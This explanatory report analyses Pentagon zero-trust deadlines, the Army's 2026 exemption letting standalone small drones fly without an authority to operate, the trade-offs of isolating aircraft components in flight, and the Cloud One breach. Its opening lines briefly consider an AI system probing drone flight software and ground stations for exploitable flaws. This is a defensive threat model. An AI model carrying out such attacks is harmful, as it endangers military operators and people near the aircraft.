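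Much of the search for flaws in flight software can also happen on the ground. An AI system could spend months examining the published code of ArduPilot or PX4, or software copied from a crashed drone, without a radio link. Isolation like seL4's would still limit the damage from a flaw the AI system found.

For now, an AI attacker would probably find the ground station and the network behind it easier to compromise than the aircraft. Access limits and activity logs, which the NGC2 prototype lacked, are among the main defences against such attacks.

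## The Pentagon's zero-trust deadlines and its exemption for small drones

The access limits and activity logs missing from the Army's NGC2 prototype are standard zero-trust controls. The Pentagon wants a basic set of such controls on all its office networks by the end of September 2027. Its deadlines for operational technology and weapons are later and much less firm. Since January 2026, the Army has let units fly small drones without an authority to operate, provided the drones stay off military networks.

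### 152 activities and a soft date for weapons

The 2022 defence authorisation act directed the Pentagon to work on zero trust for office systems, operational technology and weapons. The Pentagon started with office systems and divided the work into 152 activities, such as taking an inventory of users. It calls the basic level "target" and the higher one "advanced".

| Systems | Basic level | Due by end of | Advanced level | Due by end of |
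|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office networks | 91 activities | fiscal 2027 | 61 activities | fiscal 2032 |
| Operational technology | 84 outcomes | fiscal 2030, provisional | 21 outcomes | fiscal 2033, provisional |
| Weapons | not yet defined | 2035 or later, a soft goal | not yet defined | no date |

Randy Resnick of the Pentagon's zero-trust office gave the dates for operational technology in a December 2025 speech and warned that they might change, DefenseScoop reported. The guidance, which the Pentagon published a month earlier, sets no deadline, according to MeriTalk.

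That guidance divides operational technology into two layers. The operational layer contains equipment that resembles office computers, such as operators' workstations and servers. The process control layer contains the devices that run sensors, motors and other machinery. On an unmanned aircraft, the ground station would roughly correspond to the first layer and the flight controller to the second. The division is useful because a security control that is safe on a workstation may be dangerous on a device that runs motors.

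Weapons are the least developed part of the programme. In 2025 Resnick suggested fiscal 2035 "and beyond" as the goal for zero trust in weapons systems, but called the date a placeholder (Breaking Defense, *DoD floats 2035 as goal for zero trust in weapons systems*). His office lacked expertise in the electronics inside a weapon, and he doubted that every weapon should comply, despite the instruction from Congress.

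Resnick expected a second strategy that would also cover weapons around March 2026. Neither that strategy nor the separate guidance for weapons seems to have come out by early December, though the Pentagon may have circulated drafts internally. Bernstein (2026) reported on 3 December, in *Pentagon turns cybersecurity focus to weapons systems, operational technology*, that defence leaders were working to secure old hardware as part of a wider push to make systems withstand cyberattacks. Old hardware is a large part of the problem because an aircraft designed decades ago may have no spare computing power for new checks.

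There is also reason to doubt the 2027 date for office networks. On 9 November 2026, less than 11 months before the deadline, the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's network, was still looking for a company to build a prototype for managing identities and credentials (Mitchell, 2026, *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*). The agency calls this capability the "critical first layer" of its zero-trust design. The armed services can check logins with their own identity systems, but the lack of the prototype makes it harder to apply the same rules everywhere.

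Two weeks later, the agency's head, Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, said the Pentagon still needed more training and a standard architecture (Harper, 2026, *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization*). In September he had blamed decades of delayed maintenance for leaving Pentagon networks in "potential peril" (*Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’*, 2026).

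Civilian agencies are struggling with an earlier step, planning for zero trust. GAO's *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance* (2026) found that 17 of 22 agencies had not fully followed federal guidance in their plans, partly because they were short of staff and money. The audit didn't cover the Pentagon, and it examined plans rather than defences.

### Timing and safety on an aircraft

In late 2024, the Air Force office responsible for the cyber resilience of weapons asked Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute how to adapt zero trust to aircraft. The university's *Software Engineering Institute Researchers Rethink Cybersecurity for Modern Defense* describes the result, which pairs zero-trust principles such as least privilege with the trade-offs they create on a weapon.

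One trade-off is the delay that authentication and encryption add. Suppose a flight controller adjusts its motors 400 times a second, or once every 2.5 milliseconds. *Tactical Edge Triad Architecture*, the preprint on disconnected systems, estimates that an access decision made on board takes 15 milliseconds. If the flight controller waited for that decision before every adjustment, each adjustment would come six cycles late, and the aircraft would probably become unstable. The runtime monitor that checks MAVLink commands added only about 0.25 milliseconds, a tenth of one cycle.

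An engineer can therefore make the slow decision once, when one component first connects to another, and protect later messages with a quick check. This is weaker than examining every message in full, because an attacker who takes over the component after it connects keeps its permissions until the next slow check.

Safety and cooperation with other forces also limit what engineers can do. A strict identity check might lock out a technician who needs to make an urgent repair, or block data from an allied aircraft with different credentials. Chris Alberts, who worked on the study, points out that a control suitable for an aircraft parked for maintenance may be too slow or restrictive during a high-speed rescue.

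The Carnegie Mellon work lists things to consider but doesn't include a maximum delay or a rule for choosing between two risks. Alberts hopes to develop it into a method that does. The institute's main contribution so far is to show that the right setting depends on what the aircraft is doing, so a single checklist for all conditions would be a mistake.

### Isolating a laptop and an aircraft

Automatic isolation of a suspect device shows the problem well. On an office network it works like this:

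1. Monitoring software notices that a laptop is copying far more files than usual.
2. The policy engine lowers its trust in the laptop, and the policy administrator closes the laptop's connections.
3. The laptop keeps one channel, to the security team.
4. An analyst examines it and either restores access or wipes it.

The same steps on an aircraft in flight could cut off the operator, the navigation receiver or the flight controller, and the battery may run out before the analyst finishes.

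The decision can be put as a simple rule. Isolation is worthwhile when

probability of a real attack × loss if the intruder stays > cost of isolation

Suppose a lost aircraft costs $1 million and an abandoned mission costs $50,000. Cutting the radio link ends the mission and carries a 20 per cent chance of losing the aircraft, so its expected cost is $50,000 + 0.2 × $1 million, or $250,000. Shutting down the flight controller loses both the mission and the aircraft. The other figures in the table are also hypothetical.

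| What the software isolates | Cost of isolation | Loss if a real intruder stays | Isolate when an attack is more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office laptop | $200 | $40,000 | 0.5% |
| Parked aircraft | $2,000 | $1 million | 0.2% |
| Radio link in flight | $250,000 | $1 million | 25% |
| Flight controller in flight | $1.05 million | $1 million | never |

A weak alarm justifies isolating a parked aircraft, but the same alarm in flight should usually trigger a milder response, such as refusing new routes or asking the operator to confirm commands over a second link.

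If the aircraft is armed and an intruder could turn it on friendly troops, at a cost of $10 million, the threshold for cutting the link falls to 2.5 per cent, and even shutting down the flight controller makes sense above 10.5 per cent. Crashing the aircraft may be better than letting an intruder control it, but software should not make that choice near people without very strong evidence.

Isolating one component is usually better than isolating the whole aircraft. If only the camera software behaves oddly, the aircraft can cut it off and keep flying without video, provided engineers have already separated the components with a kernel such as seL4.

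The software also has to detect whether the aircraft is parked or flying. An attacker who causes it to register a flying aircraft as parked could trigger the stricter rules in mid-air. The detection function therefore needs at least as much protection as the control that depends on it.

### The Army's exemption for small drones

The U.S. Army's *Department of the Army Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Cybersecurity Interim Guidance* (2026) applies to drones weighing up to 55 pounds (25 kilograms) in the regular Army, the National Guard and the Reserve, but not to drones that collect intelligence. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, signed it on 29 January 2026, four months after defending the Army's response to the NGC2 memo.

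Garciga defines a "closed loop" as the drone, the devices that control it, and any viewing screens or other attachments. If none of these connects to the Department of War Information Network, the drone counts as standalone and doesn't need an authority to operate or an authority to connect, which is a separate approval for joining a network.

| Type of drone | Flying standalone | Joining the military network |
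|---|---|---|
| On the approved list, Blue UAS Select | No authority to operate needed | Already has one, but needs any additional controls and an authority to connect |
| Not on the list and without an existing approval | No authority to operate needed | Needs a full assessment for both approvals |
| Contains critical parts from a covered foreign entity | No authority to operate needed, but buying restrictions still apply | Barred from Army networks unless Garciga's office grants an exception |

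The reasoning is that an authority to operate mainly protects the network from the drone. A drone that never connects to the network can't give an intruder a way into it, so a lengthy assessment would protect little besides the drone itself. An enemy who captures such a drone also gains less, because the drone should hold no credentials for the wider network.

Garciga acknowledges that buying networked small drones quickly and in large numbers "will require the Army to assume more cybersecurity risk". The policy implements a July 2025 order in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the services to treat small drones as consumables and let colonels buy and test them directly.

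A standalone drone is also less useful because it can't send its video straight to NGC2. Its operator has to describe a target by voice or type the coordinates into another device, which is slow and error-prone. Once units depend on these drones, they will probably be tempted to connect them.

### What the closed loop leaves exposed

Keeping a drone off the network doesn't stop jamming, false GPS signals or forged commands. The exemption also removes an assessment that might have caught a drone flying with MAVLink message signing off. Garciga requires commanders to protect the data a drone uses, stores or transmits, but doesn't tell them how.

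The definition of a closed loop also fails to address the public internet, ruling out only connections to the military network. A soldier could connect the controller to the manufacturer's website to download an update, and the drone would still seem to count as standalone. A corrupted update could then reach the drone without passing through a military computer.

Memory cards can also carry malicious software onto or off a standalone drone. If a soldier takes a card from the drone and puts it into an office computer, malicious software on the card may reach the network even though the drone never connected to it. The Department of War had warned about this risk in its guidance on operational technology about two months before the Army adopted its exemption. The two policies are compatible only if a unit treats isolation as protection for the network and still secures the drone.

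Garciga forbids connections "before, during, or after operation", so a controller that has flown a mission may not join the network later without approval. Somebody could still connect one by mistake. Suppose a brigade has 500 controllers, and each month there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody plugs any given controller into an office computer to charge it or copy a video. The brigade should expect five such mistakes a month. They do little harm if the office computer and its network refuse unknown devices, so the exemption for drones works best on a network that already has zero trust.

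### Approved drones and foreign parts

A drone on the Blue UAS Select list has an authority to operate through what the Army calls a type accreditation, in which one assessment covers every copy of a model, so each unit doesn't have to repeat the work. Any attachment that needs a connection, such as a new camera, must be included in the platform's approval. The Army expected a separate online marketplace for drones to be fully running with its own accreditation by 1 April 2026.

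This list approves drone models, whereas Ukraine's Starlink allow-list registered individual terminals. A drone altered between the factory and the unit would therefore still count as approved. Attestation could reveal the change if the drone has the necessary chip. Software updates cause a similar problem, because a unit may fly a different version from the one the assessors examined.

The limits on foreign parts address the risk that a supplier might act for a hostile state. The ban Congress imposed on the Pentagon in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2020 included Chinese flight controllers, radios, cameras and ground-control software. These are sensible choices, since a doctored flight controller can crash the aircraft and a doctored radio can leak its position. The ban left out motors and batteries, which are hard to obtain in large numbers without Chinese suppliers but are less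 useful to a hacker.

A part's country of origin is weak evidence of how well it was programmed. An American radio with a memory fault is as easy to exploit as a Chinese one with the same fault, and open-source flight software has contributors from many countries. The rule reduces the risk of deliberate sabotage, which is very hard to find by testing, but it shouldn't replace tests for ordinary flaws.

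Garciga's ban on foreign critical parts concerns connections to Army networks, but he also requires standalone drones to comply with Hegseth's order, which kept the legal limits on drone purchases. A commander who read only the sentence about networks could easily conclude, wrongly, that a Chinese drone was acceptable as long as it stayed off Army networks.

### Speed or security?

The best argument for the exemption is that small drones become outdated quickly. If approval takes four months and the enemy learns to counter a model six months after it goes on sale, a unit that waits for approval gets two useful months from the drone instead of six. Soldiers who train with the drone early will also find practical faults that a security assessor would miss.

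The risk is also easier to accept when a drone is cheap and the unit expects to lose it. A lengthy assessment of a $2,000 drone could cost more than the first batch, and a brigade is usually better off with an imperfect drone than with none.

The opposing argument is that an attack can cost more than the price of one drone, because every copy of a model has the same flaws. If an enemy learns to take over a model, an army with 5,000 copies may lose the use of all of them when it needs them most. A colonel can judge whether a mission is worth losing a drone, but usually has no staff who can inspect its firmware. The colonel is also little affected if the same flaw grounds another unit's drones.

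The exemption seems reasonable for drones a unit uses for training or expects to lose within days. It is harder to defend for armed drones that fly near friendly troops, unless they must meet some minimum standard. The Army could require signed commands, a different random key for each drone, and updates only from a verified source. A unit could check all of this in an afternoon, so the requirement would use up little of the time the exemption is meant to save.

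### The Cloud One breach

A completed approval doesn't guarantee security either. On 27 November 2026, Reuters reported that intruders had got into Cloud One, the cloud service that runs scores of Air Force applications (Stone and Satter, 2026, *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*). One of these applications combines air-defence radar data from across North America, and another tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 sites.

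Three people told Reuters about the breach, and two said it was discovered during an upgrade within the previous month or so. Reuters could not establish who the hackers were or whether they had stolen data. A day later, one anonymous source told the Associated Press that the breach was "a minor nuisance," that it had not affected classified or mission-critical systems, and that the military had dealt with the threat. ABC News carried the AP report as *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026).

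The accounts are hard to reconcile. Reuters' sources described disruption across the platform and said investigators had called in Cyber Command, the military's cyber force. The White House National Security Council is also investigating. That response suggests officials took the breach seriously, though they might do the same for any intrusion into such a large system. The disruption is fairly well supported, but there is no public evidence that the intruders stole data or interfered with any aircraft.

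The Associated Press's source said the break-in happened in early 2026, and Reuters' sources said it was discovered in roughly October or November. If both are right, the intruders went unnoticed for at least six months, which may be the most worrying detail.

According to Inquisitr's *Hackers breach US Air Force's Cloud One platform, Reuters reports* (2026), a second-hand account produced with AI tools, one of Reuters' sources said that the hackers had used a software flaw to reach the control plane, the part of a cloud service that manages the rest. The source said this access could, in theory, have let them check the status of military aircraft. A compromised control plane is roughly the cloud equivalent of the compromised policy administrator that Rose and colleagues warned about.

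The lockdown that followed the breach also kept the Air Force from updating existing applications on the platform, according to Inquisitr, so staff could not fix newly disclosed flaws. The lockdown may have been necessary, but it shows that isolating even an office system can leave known weaknesses open.

Before the breach, the Air Force had described the service as "pre-enabled" for zero-trust compliance in the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Cloud One expands in midst of Great Power Competition*. "Pre-enabled" doesn't mean that the service had completed all 91 basic activities, and nobody has said publicly which controls were working when the hackers got in, so the breach doesn't show that zero trust failed. Zero trust also assumes that some break-ins will succeed. Experts in Bernstein's *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks* (2026) said that zero trust is a moving target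 and not an end state.

### Do completed activities measure protection?

A list of activities lets a commander see what is missing and ask for money to fix it, and lets Congress see which service is behind. Without one, a large organisation could describe almost any purchase as progress towards zero trust.

The number of completed activities is a poor measure of safety because the activities are not equally important. A network that had completed 88 of the 91 would score 97 per cent even if it lacked limits on users' access, logs of what users do, and checks on outside software, the same three gaps as the NGC2 prototype.

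Counting blocked attacks can mislead in a different way. According to Inquisitr, Cloud One's leaders wrote in 2023 that the platform had a "100% success rate" against a "staggering" number of attempts to get in. Defenders can count only the attempts they notice, so an undetected intrusion would not lower that rate.

In its 2022 Cyber Resilience Strategy for Defence, Britain's Ministry of Defence aimed to harden its critical functions significantly by 2026 and to make all defence organisations resilient to known vulnerabilities and attack methods by 2030. From 2023 it moved away from having a separate official accredit each system. Under its Secure by Design policy, the senior person in charge of a project is responsible for its security throughout its life.

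The British target is closer to what matters because it describes a result rather than a list of tasks, but it is vaguer and puts no number on "significantly". Resilience to known attacks may also not be enough now that AI models can find unknown ones. Making the project's owner responsible has the same weakness as relying on an American colonel, because both are under pressure to deliver on time. The Pentagon's separate authorising officials have less reason to overlook a fault, as the NGC2 memo showed.

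The Pentagon could keep its list of 91 activities and also test whether they work. Two networks could both complete the list, yet an intruder with one stolen login might reach three applications on one and 300 on the other. The Pentagon could give a red team such a login and record how many systems the team reaches and how long defenders take to notice and to cut off the account. Repeating the test after each group of activities would show which groups made a difference.

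For an unmanned aircraft, the test would also have to include a flight with the link cut. The testers should record whether the aircraft rejects the stolen login, still accepts its real operator, and returns home.
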